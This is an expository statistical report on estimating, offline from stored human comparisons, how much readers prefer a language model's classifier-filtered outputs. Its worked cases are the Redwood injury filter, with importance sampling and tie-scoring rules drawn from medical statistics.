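# Offline estimates of human preference for filtered language model outputs

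## What is a filtered generator, and why estimate its quality offline?

Given some opening text (the prompt), a language model samples one continuation (a completion) at random from a vast number of possible ones, some of which may be unacceptable to whoever runs the model. One remedy is to leave the language model unchanged and add a classifier, a second model that scores how likely each completion is to contain the unwanted content. The system releases a completion only if its score is low enough. The language model and classifier together are called a filtered generator, while the language model alone is the unfiltered generator.

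People usually judge such a filter by what it lets through, but it also changes the text readers get when nothing was wrong, because every classifier removes some good completions too. So it matters whether people like the filtered output as much as the unfiltered output. Asking them is slow, because every adjustment to the filter creates a new system with new outputs to rate. An offline estimate instead uses comparisons people have already made. In the main worked case, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, needed to know how strict they could make a filter before readers noticed.

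### Draw, score, accept or redraw

The unfiltered generator draws a completion and the classifier scores it. If the score is below a fixed threshold, the system releases the completion; otherwise it discards the completion and draws again. A lower threshold therefore makes a stricter filter. For a given prompt, the acceptance rate *a* is the probability that a random completion passes, so the system needs 1/*a* draws on average to find one that does. If one in twenty completions passes, for example, it needs an average of twenty draws.

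This is a special case of rejection sampling, a general method for drawing from one probability distribution using samples from another. As *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it, the method keeps a draw *x* from the available distribution *p* with probability *q(x)*/(*M p(x)*), where *q* is the desired distribution and *M* is an upper bound on the ratio *q/p*. With a yes-or-no filter, this ratio is 1/*a* for every acceptable completion and zero for every unacceptable one. Setting *M* to 1/*a* makes the probability of keeping a completion one if it is acceptable and zero if it is not, so no random choice is needed.

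Resampling until the filter accepts a completion produces exactly the original distribution restricted to the accepted completions. If one accepted completion was twice as likely as another before filtering, it is still twice as likely afterwards. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows this, and also shows that no other distribution obeying the filter is closer to the original model, by a measure of distance explained below. Fine-tuning (further training of the language model on selected text) gives no such guarantee because, as Kim and colleagues point out, it never reduces the probability of a forbidden completion to zero. The guarantee covers only the classifier's verdict, so a harmful completion that the classifier scores as harmless is still accepted.

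Many papers write "rejection sampling" when they mean best-of-*n*, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. In best-of-*n*, the system draws a fixed number of completions and keeps the one with the best score, which favors extreme scores and does not preserve the original odds among acceptable completions. Some filters combine the two methods. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) drew up to four completions and released the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, which is rejection sampling. If none qualified, they used best-of-four and released the completion with the lowest score.

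Setting the threshold as low as possible can make the remaining completions worse. Suppose a story prompt ends with two swordsmen charging at each other. A lenient injury filter removes the completions in which a blade hits someone. A very strict one also removes those in which a blade nearly hits someone, somebody stumbles, or the narrator sounds worried. The remaining completions may be about the weather, which is safe but would seem odd to a reader. Strict filtering can also affect text about some groups more than others. Welbl and colleagues found that basic methods for reducing toxicity cut a model's coverage of text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects, including nontoxic text.

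### The Redwood injury filter

Ziegler and colleagues chose a deliberately simple task. The system receives three sentences of fan fiction and must add one more without introducing a new physical injury to any character. They told labelers to count anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, as well as illness, death, and news that an existing injury was worse than the prompt suggested. The team could have used another rule, but it wanted one that a large group of non-experts could apply, so that it could push reliability to levels that researchers rarely measure.

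The unfiltered generator was GPT-Neo-2.7B, an openly available language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team fine-tuned on stories from a 300-gigabyte archive of fanfiction.net. The classifier was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa V3, a text-reading model with 304 million parameters. The system drew up to 100 completions for each prompt. If the classifier rejected them all, the system output nothing, and the prompt counted as a failed prompt. The rejection thresholds were very low, between 0.0017 and 0.0021 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the classifier.

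On ordinary prompts, filtering with the baseline classifier reduced the share of completions containing an injury from about 2.4% to roughly 0.003%. Contractors deliberately attacking the most heavily trained classifier by hand could still find examples that fooled it, at about 44 minutes per example. The system dates from 2022 and uses small models, but it is relevant here because the team's method of measuring quality does not depend on model size or on what the filter screens for.

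### How strict is a filter?

The threshold is a poor measure of how strict a filter is. A score of 0.002 can mean different things for different classifiers, and even for a single classifier, the threshold doesn't show how much text the filter removes. Better summaries are all calculated from the acceptance rates of individual prompts, but they can appear very inconsistent with one another.

The simplest measure is the mean acceptance rate, which is the probability that a random completion to a random prompt passes the filter. In the Redwood test data, 2.4% of completions were injurious. The filter rejected nearly all of these and 25.5% of the safe ones, or about 27% of all completions, so the mean acceptance rate was about 73%.

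The rejection rate during resampling is the fraction of all completions the generator draws, including redraws, that the filter discards. For the Redwood filter, this was 50–60%.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the distance used by Kim and colleagues. It measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another: draw completions from the filtered generator, take the logarithm of how much more likely each one is under the filtered generator than under the unfiltered one, and average. For a filter this is easy to work out. Filtering divides the probability of every accepted completion by *a*, so the logarithm is the same for all of them and the average is

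KL = −log *a*.

With natural logarithms, a prompt with an acceptance rate of 90% contributes 0.11, a prompt at 50% contributes 0.69, and a prompt at 1% contributes 4.6. Averaging over prompts gives one number for the filter. (In the other direction, the divergence is infinite for any filter that rejects something, because the unfiltered generator sometimes produces text that the filtered one never can.) Ziegler and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that this average was 0.5, which let them compare classifiers at equal strictness. A KL of 0.5 corresponds to a geometric mean acceptance rate of *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 61%.

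So the same filter's acceptance rate can correctly be given as 73%, 61%, or somewhere between 40% and 50%, depending on how it is averaged over prompts. Suppose that 78 prompts out of 100 are easy, with an acceptance rate of 90%, and the other 22 are hard, with an acceptance rate of 15%. The mean acceptance rate is 73.5%, while the average KL is 0.50, which corresponds to an acceptance rate of 61%. If the system resamples until it accepts a completion for every prompt, the easy prompts need about 87 draws in total and the hard prompts need about 147, nearly two thirds of all draws. The system therefore makes about 233 draws to release 100 completions and discards 57% of what it draws.

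| Summary | What it averages | Redwood filter | Example above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean acceptance rate | arithmetic mean of *a* | about 73% | 73.5% |
| KL divergence | minus the log of the geometric mean of *a* | 0.5 (61%) | 0.50 (61%) |
| Share of proposals rejected | one minus the harmonic mean of *a* | 50–60% | 57% |

The ordering holds for every filter because the arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, which is never below the harmonic mean. The gaps grow as the acceptance rates spread out. The formula for the share of rejected proposals ignores the cap of 100 draws, which makes almost no difference at an acceptance rate of 15% but a large one at 1%. It helps to check which figure a source uses, because some don't specify it. The introduction to the Redwood paper, for example, says that the filter rejects "a third" of proposed completions without specifying the average,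 and a third matches neither the 27% nor the 50–60%.

### The preference rate

All of these numbers come from the classifier and the generator alone, without any reader judgments, so none of them measures quality. A filter that discards the most garbled 40% of completions for every prompt has the same KL as one that discards the most gripping 40%, but readers would prefer the first filter's output.

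Ziegler and colleagues therefore measured quality by comparison. A rater sees a prompt with two completions, one from the filtered generator and one from the unfiltered generator, and picks the better continuation or declares no preference. The filtered completion earns a comparison score of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The preference rate *Q* is the average of that score:

*Q* = E[*s*(*y*′, *y*)],

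where *y*′ is a filtered completion, *y* is an unfiltered completion for the same prompt, *s* is the comparison score, and the average runs over prompts, completions and raters. If the filter does no damage, *Q* is 50%. A filter that happened to remove mostly bad writing would score above 50%.

The alternative is to have raters score each completion, say from 1 to 10, and compare the averages. The team avoided this because absolute scores are hard to calibrate across raters, a problem that earlier work on human preferences had run into. One rater might give a 7 to a completion that another would give a 5, and if they see different mixtures of filtered and unfiltered text, the difference in their scoring habits looks like a difference in quality. A comparison largely avoids the problem because the same person reads both completions together and only which one they prefer matters.

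Comparisons also have limits. A preference rate of 49% means that raters like the filtered completions about as much as the unfiltered ones, but both could be bad. The rate also doesn't measure how much worse the losing completions are, since a slightly duller sentence and complete nonsense each count as one loss. And *Q* is an average over prompts. Most fan fiction is not about fighting, so a filter could ruin the fight scenes and still score close to 50% on randomly chosen stories. Ziegler and colleagues caution that the small loss of quality may be particular to their task, and that a larger one might appear if the system wrote longer stories one sentence at a time.

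### Why offline, and offline in which sense

The direct way to measure *Q* is to run the filtered generator, pair its outputs with unfiltered ones, and send the pairs to raters. This report calls that direct evaluation, and the Redwood paper calls it "post-hoc evaluation". It is difficult to do for every filter because there are so many. For their final experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained 100 classifiers, 25 on each of four data mixtures, and each classifier gives a different filter at each threshold.

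Human evaluation takes many ratings because the differences of interest are small. A single comparison score has a standard deviation of up to 0.5, so estimating a preference rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes around 2,400 independent comparisons, and estimating it to within one point takes around 9,600. Testing all 100 classifiers to within two points, at one threshold each, would take about 240,000 comparisons. No team would run all of those studies, but even a handful would mean waiting days to learn whether a change to a filter hurt quality. The Redwood team wanted to avoid that wait. When a filter targets abusive text, raters also have to read that text, and Welbl and colleagues warn of the emotional burden.

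"Offline" can mean reusing stored human labels or replacing human labels with a model's. In the first case, people compare pairs of completions once, and researchers use those answers to estimate how each new filter would have fared. In the second, a model judge (a reward model or language model that predicts which completion people would prefer) compares the new outputs. Neither method needs a new round of human rating. Stored labels are real human judgments, but they may include too few of the outputs a new filter produces. A model judge can compare any outputs, but its judgments may be wrong in ways that depend on the filter. Welbl and colleagues found a similar problem with automatic toxicity scores, where human raters often disagreed with high scores after strong filtering.

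In the Redwood paper and here, an offline estimate is one that reuses stored human labels. Rejection sampling makes this possible because the filter only accepts or rejects completions drawn from the unfiltered generator, and the accepted completions keep their original odds relative to one another. A researcher can therefore run a new classifier over a stored collection of unfiltered completions, and any that it accepts are a sample of the new filtered generator's output. This does not work for a fine-tuned generator, because training changes the odds among completions and the old collection no longer represents what the model writes.

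## How does the offline estimate credit wins?

Ziegler and colleagues estimate the preference rate offline from a filter's decisions on stored completions. Each completion the filter accepts keeps the score it received when people first compared it.

### From stored comparisons to a score

The procedure has five steps.

1. Sample prompts at random from the kind of text the system will see.
2. For each prompt, draw an even number of completions from the unfiltered generator and put them in pairs. The Redwood team used between 4 and 100 pairs per prompt, with more for prompts where few completions were likely to pass.
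3. Ask people to compare each pair. Every comparison produces two scores that add up to 1: either 1 and 0, or 0.5 each for a tie.
4. Run the filter under test over all the stored completions and note which ones it accepts.
5. For each prompt, average the scores of the accepted completions. Then average over prompts.

Only the last two steps change with the filter, and they take computer time but no rater time.

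Suppose a prompt has four pairs, and the filter treats them as follows.

| Pair | What the filter accepts | Scores that count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both completions | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | one completion, which lost | 0 |
| 3 | one completion, which tied | 0.5 |
| 4 | neither completion | none |

The four accepted completions earned a total of 1.5 points, so the prompt scores 1.5/4 = 0.375. Rejected completions earn no points, but they still count as opponents in comparisons. In pair 2, the accepted completion lost to a rejected one. That loss has to count because the filter would have withheld the completion the reader preferred.

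In symbols, let *s*<sub>m</sub> be the score of the first completion in pair *m*, so that the second completion's score is 1 − *s*<sub>m</sub>. Let *A*<sub>m</sub> be 1 if the filter accepts the first completion and 0 if it rejects it, and let *B*<sub>m</sub> be the same for the second completion. The score for one prompt is

*q* = Σ<sub>m</sub> [*A*<sub>m</sub>*s*<sub>m</sub> + *B*<sub>m</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>m</sub>)] / Σ<sub>m</sub> [*A*<sub>m</sub> + *B*<sub>m</sub>],

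and the offline estimate is the average of *q* over all prompts. For a failed prompt this is 0/0, and Ziegler and colleagues set *q* to 0.

The estimate should count every prompt equally, because the filtered generator responds to each prompt once, however many attempts that takes. Pooling the accepted completions from all prompts into one average is wrong because it gives more weight to prompts where completions pass easily. Take the earlier example of 78 easy prompts (90% accepted) and 22 hard ones (15% accepted), and suppose the filtered generator scores 50% on the easy prompts and 33% on the hard ones. Its preference rate is 46.3%. If every prompt has the same number of stored pairs, the hard prompts supply only 4.5% of the accepted completions, and the pooled average is 49.2%, which hides most of the loss on the hard prompts.

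Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem when they estimated how often injuries got past the filter. There they corrected for it by weighting each prompt by one over its acceptance rate, which they measured by running the classifier on 100 extra completions.

### A slip in the printed formula

Anyone who implements the estimator from the paper's appendix needs to know whether a human label of *μ* = 1 means the rater preferred the first completion or the second. The appendix marks the second completion in each pair with a prime. It first defines *μ* for comparing two different generators, where *μ* is 1 if the rater prefers the primed completion, because that completion comes from the generator under test. In the offline procedure, both completions come from the unfiltered generator, and the prime only shows which one is second. The offline formula multiplies *μ* by the acceptance of the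 first completion, and 1 − *μ* by the acceptance of the second.

If *μ* keeps its earlier meaning, the formula gives every accepted completion its opponent's score, and the worked example comes out as 2.5/4 = 0.625 instead of 0.375. In general, this reading yields one minus the preference rate, except that failed prompts still score 0. The step that collects the labels doesn't specify a direction, so *μ* there could also mean the first completion's score, which would make the formula correct. The appendix supports this second reading, since it describes estimating a filter's quality "by looking at how many contests it wins".

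A reversed estimate would be easy to miss because preference rates for reasonable filters are close to 50%. It would turn 49% into 51%, for example, which is just as plausible. A simple test is to run the code on a made-up filter that accepts only the winner of each comparison. This filter should score 100% on every prompt with a winner, but reversed code would give it 0%.

### Why the old scores are still valid

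The stored pairs already include the kind of comparison that defines *Q*. Filtering doesn't change the relative odds of the completions it accepts, so a stored completion that passes is a draw from the filtered generator. Its opponent is drawn independently from the unfiltered generator, so knowing that the first completion passed doesn't help predict the opponent. The rater's judgment doesn't depend on the filter either, because the rater saw only the two texts.

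The formula has two terms because either completion in a pair can serve as the filtered one. Using both terms also cancels any tendency raters have to favor the completion they read first, because an accepted completion is equally likely to be in either position.

The argument relies on the opponents being unfiltered. If an analyst discarded every pair with a rejected completion, every filter would score exactly 50%, because both completions in every remaining pair would be accepted. If the analyst kept only the mixed pairs, in which exactly one completion passes, the result would be the accepted-versus-rejected score *w*, which exaggerates the difference a reader would notice. The argument also relies on the stored pairs being random. A team that had saved only the pairs its raters found interesting, or had always paired a model's completion with a human-written one, would have the wrong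 opponents.

The estimator averages observed wins, so it makes no assumption about the structure of people's preferences. Many methods for learning from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each completion a single hidden quality score and calculates its chance of beating another completion from the difference between their scores. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* that real preferences probably violate this model, since people can be inconsistent and can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

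### Separating how much a filter removes from what it removes

For a single prompt, the preference rate depends on only two numbers. Consider a filtered completion and its unfiltered opponent. With probability *a*, the acceptance rate, the opponent is also a completion that the filter would accept. Both are then random draws from the same collection of accepted text, so neither has an advantage and the filtered completion scores one half on average. With probability 1 − *a*, the opponent is a completion that the filter would reject, and the filtered completion scores *w* on average. Therefore

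*Q* = *a*/2 + (1 − *a*)*w*.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives a form that is often easier to use:

*Q* − 1/2 = (1 − *a*)(*w* − 1/2).

The left side is the change in quality. On the right, 1 − *a* is the fraction of completions the filter removes, and *w* − 1/2 is how much better the accepted text is than the rejected text. A filter can score 49% by removing 10% of completions that readers moderately prefer (*w* = 0.4) or by removing 2% of completions that readers always prefer (*w* = 0), so *Q* alone is not enough to tell these very different filters apart.

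The same split works exactly on the stored data. In the worked example, two of the four accepted completions faced another accepted completion, and their average score was 0.5. The other two faced rejected completions and scored 0 and 0.5, an average of 0.25. The two groups are the same size, so the overall average is (0.5 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375, as before.

When the filter accepts both completions in a pair, their scores add up to 1 whichever one the rater chose, so the pair contributes an average of one half. When it accepts neither, the pair contributes nothing. The rater's choice therefore affects the estimate only in mixed pairs, where the filter accepts exactly one completion. For a prompt with acceptance rate *a*, a random pair is mixed with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), which is at most one half and falls to 18% at an acceptance rate of 90%.

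The estimate ignores 82% of the ratings, but the ignored pairs with two accepted completions add no noise because their average is one half by construction. Suppose a prompt has an acceptance rate of 90%, raters never declare ties, and the filter has no effect on quality. The prompt's score from four stored pairs then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with 0.25 for four new comparisons between filtered and unfiltered completions, scored in the ordinary way. The new comparisons are noisier because most of them would measure chance differences between two completions that the filter accepts.

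Over many prompts, *Q* is the average of *a*/2 + (1 − *a*)*w*. The second form still holds if *a* is the mean acceptance rate and *w* is an average weighted by each prompt's rejection rate, 1 − *a*. So the prompts where the filter removes the most text influence the score most. In the example of 78 easy and 22 hard prompts, the hard prompts have 71% of the weight. This is appropriate, since the filter hardly changes what readers see on the easy ones, but it means an offline estimate can depend heavily on a small part of the data.

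### How far from 50% can a filter score?

The accepted-versus-rejected score can't go below 0 or above 1. Putting those values into the formula gives the lowest and highest possible preference rates:

*a*/2 ≤ *Q* ≤ 1 − *a*/2.

A filter reaches the lower bound if readers always prefer the text it rejects, and the upper bound if they never do.

| Acceptance rate | Lowest possible *Q* | Highest possible *Q* | *Q* if *w* = 40% | Share of pairs that are mixed |
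|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 49.9% | 2% |
| 90% | 45% | 55% | 49% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 45% | 50% |
| 15% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 41.5% | 26% |

A filter that rejects one completion in a hundred will score between 49.5% and 50.5% whatever it rejects. Readers comparing random outputs would hardly notice whether it had deleted the most gripping sentence in every hundred or the only sentence of gibberish. A lenient filter scores near 50% mostly because it rejects so little, so the score is weak evidence that it rejects the worse completions.

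Ziegler and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which they could be 95% confident that the preference rate was above 48%. Any filter with a mean acceptance rate above 96% automatically has a true preference rate above 48%, because half of 96% is 48%, so the requirement only tests stricter filters. The Redwood filter accepted about 73% of random completions and could have scored anywhere from 36.5% to 63.5%, so a result close to 50% was informative.

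For several prompts, the bounds use the arithmetic mean of the acceptance rates. Two filters with the same KL divergence can have different bounds, because the KL divergence determines only the geometric mean of those rates. Setting filters to equal KL divergence, as the Redwood team did when choosing between classifiers, therefore doesn't guarantee that the bounds allow the same loss of quality.

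Reporting *w* and the mean acceptance rate alongside *Q* is useful. Only *w* requires human ratings. The acceptance rate is easy to measure precisely by generating more completions and running the classifier on them.

### The estimate as importance sampling

Importance sampling is a general statistical method for estimating an average under a desired distribution using draws from an available one. It weights each draw by its probability under the desired distribution divided by its probability under the available one. For a filter, this is the same ratio that appears in rejection sampling. It equals 1/*a* for every accepted completion, where *a* is the fraction of completions accepted, and 0 for every rejected one. If a quarter of completions pass, each accepted completion counts four times to make up for the three rejected for every one accepted.

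Xu and colleagues give the version for comparisons. They were interested in training language models and don't discuss filters, but they needed to know how often people would prefer a new model to an old one when all the stored comparisons were between outputs of the old one. Write *ρ* for the importance weight, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ for the two stored completions, and *Z* for a label that equals 1 if the first one wins and 0 if it loses. Then

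*Q* = ½ E[*ρ*(*Y*₁)*Z* + *ρ*(*Y*₂)(1 − *Z*)].

Each completion's weight multiplies its own score here, so the labels point the right way. The formula also works with ties if *Z* can be 0.5. As Xu and colleagues point out, it uses every comparison twice, once from each side, which reduces the variance. Substituting the filter's weights gives, for one prompt with *M* pairs, the estimate

(total score of the accepted completions) / (2*Ma*).

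The denominator is how many of the 2*M* stored completions should pass on average. The Redwood estimator instead divides by how many actually passed. Statisticians call this change self-normalization, and it has advantages and disadvantages.

One advantage of dividing by the actual number of accepted completions is that the result is always a possible preference rate. Suppose a prompt has four pairs of completions and a filter accepts 10% of completions for that prompt. Only one completion passes, and it wins. Dividing by the expected number, 0.8, gives an impossible preference rate of 125%. Dividing by the actual number gives 100%, which is possible, though still a poor estimate because it rests on a single completion. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, note this property and add that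 the self-normalized estimator usually has a small variance in practice. It is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

Accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance can greatly reduce error when importance weights vary a lot. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment on ranked lists in which self-normalization reduced the mean squared error of one estimator from 315 to 10.6. Its squared bias rose from about 1 to 4, while its variance fell from 314 to 6.5. In another setting, self-normalization reduced the error only from 1.5 to 1.4. A filter gives all accepted completions for a prompt equal weight, so reducing the effect of extreme weights helps less.

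For a filter, one can calculate the bias directly. Suppose *T* of a prompt's 2*M* stored completions pass. From the position of any one of them, 2*M* − *T* of the other 2*M* − 1 completions are rejected, so its opponent is a rejected completion with probability (2*M* − *T*)/(2*M* − 1). Now average over the possible values of *T*. If the chance that nothing passes is small enough to ignore, the expected share of rejected opponents is

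(1 − *a*) × 2*M*/(2*M* − 1),

which is slightly more than the correct value of 1 − *a*. The estimator therefore exaggerates the distance between *Q* and 50% by a factor of 2*M*/(2*M* − 1). With four pairs, the factor is 8/7. A true preference rate of 49% comes out as 48.9% on average, and a true rate of 45% comes out as 44.3%.

This error is small and makes a harmful filter look slightly worse than it is, which is the safer direction for a team worried about quality. It shrinks only with more pairs per prompt, not with more prompts, because the division happens separately for each prompt. A team that needed more accuracy could measure *a* with additional unlabeled completions, as the Redwood team did for its estimate of the injury rate, and use the formula with 2*Ma* in the denominator. That version is unbiased if *a* is exact, but its result isn't guaranteed to be between 0 and 1.

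### A relative of replaying old web traffic

Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old system to estimate how a new one would perform. A policy is any rule for choosing what to do or show. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes an early version, which estimates how often visitors to Yahoo's front page would click if a new algorithm chose the articles. Testing every algorithm on live visitors was expensive and risked annoying them, so the team went through records of past visits in which the site had chosen an article at random. They took the records one at a time and counted whether the visitor clicked only if the new algorithm would have picked the same article for that visitor.

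With *K* articles to choose from, a record stays in with probability 1/*K*, so it takes about *KT* records to obtain *T* usable ones. Similarly, a filter that accepts completions with probability *a* needs about *T*/*a* stored completions to obtain *T* accepted ones. Li and colleagues also found the bias described above. With a fixed set of records, the number that stay in is random, so dividing by it can bias the estimate, but for a fixed rule the estimate becomes accurate as the set grows. Their replayed results agreed well with tests on live traffic.

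Applying this idea to two different language models is much harder. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked whether human ratings of one model's responses could evaluate another model without a new study. They measured how often the response a model ranks first is also people's favorite in a list of that model's responses, whereas the preference rate compares a completion from the new system with one from the old. The weighting principle is the same, though, and Bhargava and colleagues explain that its main weakness is that the weights can be very large when the two models behave differently, which makes the estimate unreliable. In simulated tests with only seven possible responses, plain importance weighting was the worst of their estimators when people ranked all seven. They did better with methods that ignored the order in which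 the model produced the responses or used a learned model of people's preferences to reduce the noise.

A filter avoids most of this difficulty. Its weights can never exceed 1/*a*, and computing them requires only the classifier's verdicts, not the probability that the language model would write a particular sentence. The filtered generator can also produce only what the unfiltered generator could, so in principle the stored collection covers every category of filtered output, although a small collection may miss one by chance.

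Fine-tuned generators lose these advantages. In theory, importance weights can still be used to evaluate one with the old comparisons, as long as the original model had some chance of writing everything the new one writes. But the weights would be ratios of the two models' probabilities for entire completions. These ratios can differ by orders of magnitude from one completion to the next, so a handful of old comparisons could determine the whole result.

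## How should ties count?

Redwood's raters could mark two completions as the same quality, and Ziegler and colleagues counted such a tie as half a win for each completion. The offline estimate would be wrong without this rule.

### Why half a win?

Suppose a tie earned each completion *c* points, and compare the unfiltered generator with itself. If raters declare a tie in a fraction *t* of comparisons, each side wins half of the rest on average, so the expected score is

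(1 − *t*)/2 + *ct* = 1/2 + *t*(*c* − 1/2).

A filter that rejects nothing scores 50% at every tie rate only if *c*, the credit for a tie, is 0.5. If ties earned no credit and raters called a tie in 55% of comparisons, this filter would score 22.5%, even though its output would be no different from the unfiltered generator's.

Counting a tie as one half also makes the two scores in every pair add up to 1, which the formula *Q* = *a*/2 + (1 − *a*)*w* requires. If ties counted as 0, pairs with two accepted completions would average less than one half, and a filter's score would depend partly on how often raters called those pairs ties.

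Dropping ties also gives 50% when a generator faces itself, because the remaining wins and losses balance on average. But if an estimator averages within each prompt, a prompt whose accepted completions all tied would have no score, even though raters found the filtered text just as good. Pooling the comparisons from all prompts avoids this problem, but it gives more weight to prompts where raters often had a preference.

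### One set of results, seven figures

Suppose a filtered generator wins 20 comparisons out of 100, loses 25 and ties 55.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit | (20 + 27.5)/100 | 47.5% | How often would the filtered completion win if a coin toss settled every tie? |
| Ties dropped | 20/45 | 44.4% | When raters have a preference, how often is it for the filtered completion? |
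| Ties as losses | 20/100 | 20% | How often is the filtered completion better? |
| Ties as wins | (20 + 55)/100 | 75% | How often is the filtered completion at least as good? |
| Net difference | 20 − 25 | −5 points | How many more comparisons in a hundred does it win than lose? |
| Win odds | 47.5/52.5 | 0.905 | What are its odds of winning if a coin toss settles ties? |
| Win ratio | 20/25 | 0.8 | How many wins does it have for each loss? |

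Every figure is correct, but those that count ties as wins or as losses are easy to misread without the same figure for the other side. For example, the filtered completion was at least as good 75% of the time, which sounds favorable on its own, but the unfiltered completion was at least as good 80% of the time.

When ties get half credit, the preference rate *Q* is 50% plus half the net difference, and the win odds are *Q*/(1 − *Q*), so all three contain the same information. The win ratio is *P*/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the preference rate with ties dropped. *P*'s distance from 50% is *Q*'s distance divided by the fraction of comparisons that were not ties. Here, that is 2.5 points divided by 0.45, or 5.6 points.

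The Redwood team's 48% minimum only makes sense together with its tie rule. If raters tied 55% of the time, a filter that scores 49% with half credit for ties would score 47.8% with ties dropped and fail to meet the minimum. The choice of rule can also change which filter looks better. For example, if one filter has 20 wins, 25 losses and 55 ties, and another has 45 wins, 52 losses and 3 ties, the first scores higher with half credit (47.5% to 46.5%), but the second scores higher with ties dropped (46.4% to 44.4%).

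### Half credit in medical statistics

Half credit is a standard measure in medicine, where researchers often want to know whether a patient on one treatment would do better than a patient on another. Brunner (2020), in *The Success-Odds*, writes it as

*θ* = P(*X* > *Y*) + ½P(*X* = *Y*),

where *X* and *Y* are the outcomes of two randomly chosen patients, one from each group. This is the probability behind the Mann–Whitney test, a common test of whether one group tends to have higher values than another. The test dates from 1947, and a 1955 paper by Putter extended it to ties. Many statisticians know it in a form that ranks all the patients together, and *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (2019) shows that adding half the ties to the wins is equivalent to giving tied patients the average of their ranks.

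The preference rate has the same form, and *θ* can be interpreted in the same way. However, the standard errors for clinical trials do not apply because the data are different. A trial measures each patient once and compares every treated patient with every control, whereas a rater directly compares two completions of one prompt.

Medical researchers also use the other measures in the table. *Win Statistics in Observational Cancer Research* defines the win ratio, the win odds and the "net benefit", which is the net difference above. *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out* notes that the win ratio and win odds are about the same when there are few ties, but they can differ a lot when there are many. In the cardiovascular trial TRILUMINATE, the treatment had 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties, which gives a win ratio of 1.48 but win odds of 1.28. *Fallacies of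 Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* uses this case to argue that ignoring ties exaggerates a treatment's effect.

Brunner's main objection to the win ratio is that it can rise when measurements get worse. In one example, two treatments have five patients each. With precise measurements there are no ties, and the win ratio and win odds (which Brunner calls success odds) are both 2.125. Brunner then rounds the measurements more and more coarsely. As the share of ties rises to 16%, 24% and 64%, the win ratio rises to 2.5, then 2.8, and then becomes infinite because there are no losses left. The win odds stay at 2.125. Brunner points out that this also makes the win ratio open to manipulation.

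Another of Brunner's examples resembles a lenient filter. If one treatment succeeds for 82.1% of patients and another for 60%, the win ratio is 3.06. If the success rates are 99% and 97%, the win ratio is still 3.06, although 96% of pairs now tie. The win odds fall from 1.57 to 1.04, which better reflects how rarely the choice of treatment matters.

A preference study can also have coarser measurements, for example if its instructions encourage raters to declare a tie whenever two completions are close. This affects half credit less than the win ratio, but it can still change the result. Brunner chose the rounding in the first example so that *θ* would not change. Suppose instead that raters who had to choose would prefer the filtered completion in 45 comparisons and the unfiltered one in 55. When allowed to declare ties, they do so in 25 of the 45 and 30 of the 55. This again gives 20 wins,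 25 losses and 55 ties, but the preference rate has risen from 45% to 47.5%. If a filter mostly makes text slightly duller, a generous tie option can therefore make the filter look less harmful than it is.

### Models with a parameter for ties

The Bradley–Terry model's hidden quality scores can be written as positive strengths, *π*. A filtered generator f then beats an unfiltered generator u with probability *π*<sub>f</sub>/(*π*<sub>f</sub> + *π*<sub>u</sub>), and otherwise u wins, so the model doesn't allow ties. Two extensions add a parameter for ties, and *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the formulas for both.

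Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, assumes that a rater perceives the difference between two items with some random error. If the perceived difference is below a threshold, the rater can't tell the items apart and declares a tie, as *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) explains. With a threshold parameter *κ* of at least 1, the probabilities are

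P(win) = *π*<sub>f</sub>/(*π*<sub>f</sub> + *κπ*<sub>u</sub>)

P(loss) = *π*<sub>u</sub>/(*κπ*<sub>f</sub> + *π*<sub>u</sub>)

P(tie) = (*κ*² − 1)*π*<sub>f</sub>*π*<sub>u</sub> / [(*π*<sub>f</sub> + *κπ*<sub>u</sub>)(*κπ*<sub>f</sub> + *π*<sub>u</sub>)].

Davidson's version, from 1970, starts from a rule about choice proposed by the psychologist Duncan Luce. The rule requires the ratio of wins to losses to equal the ratio of the two strengths. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule. Davidson keeps it by making the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the strengths:

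P(win) = *π*<sub>f</sub>/*D*, P(loss) = *π*<sub>u</sub>/*D*, P(tie) = *ν*√(*π*<sub>f</sub>*π*<sub>u</sub>)/*D*,

where *D* = *π*<sub>f</sub> + *π*<sub>u</sub> + *ν*√(*π*<sub>f</sub>*π*<sub>u</sub>) and *ν* controls how common ties are. Two equally strong competitors tie with probability *ν*/(2 + *ν*). In both models, ties become more likely as the strengths get closer, and both reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties are impossible (*κ* = 1 or *ν* = 0).

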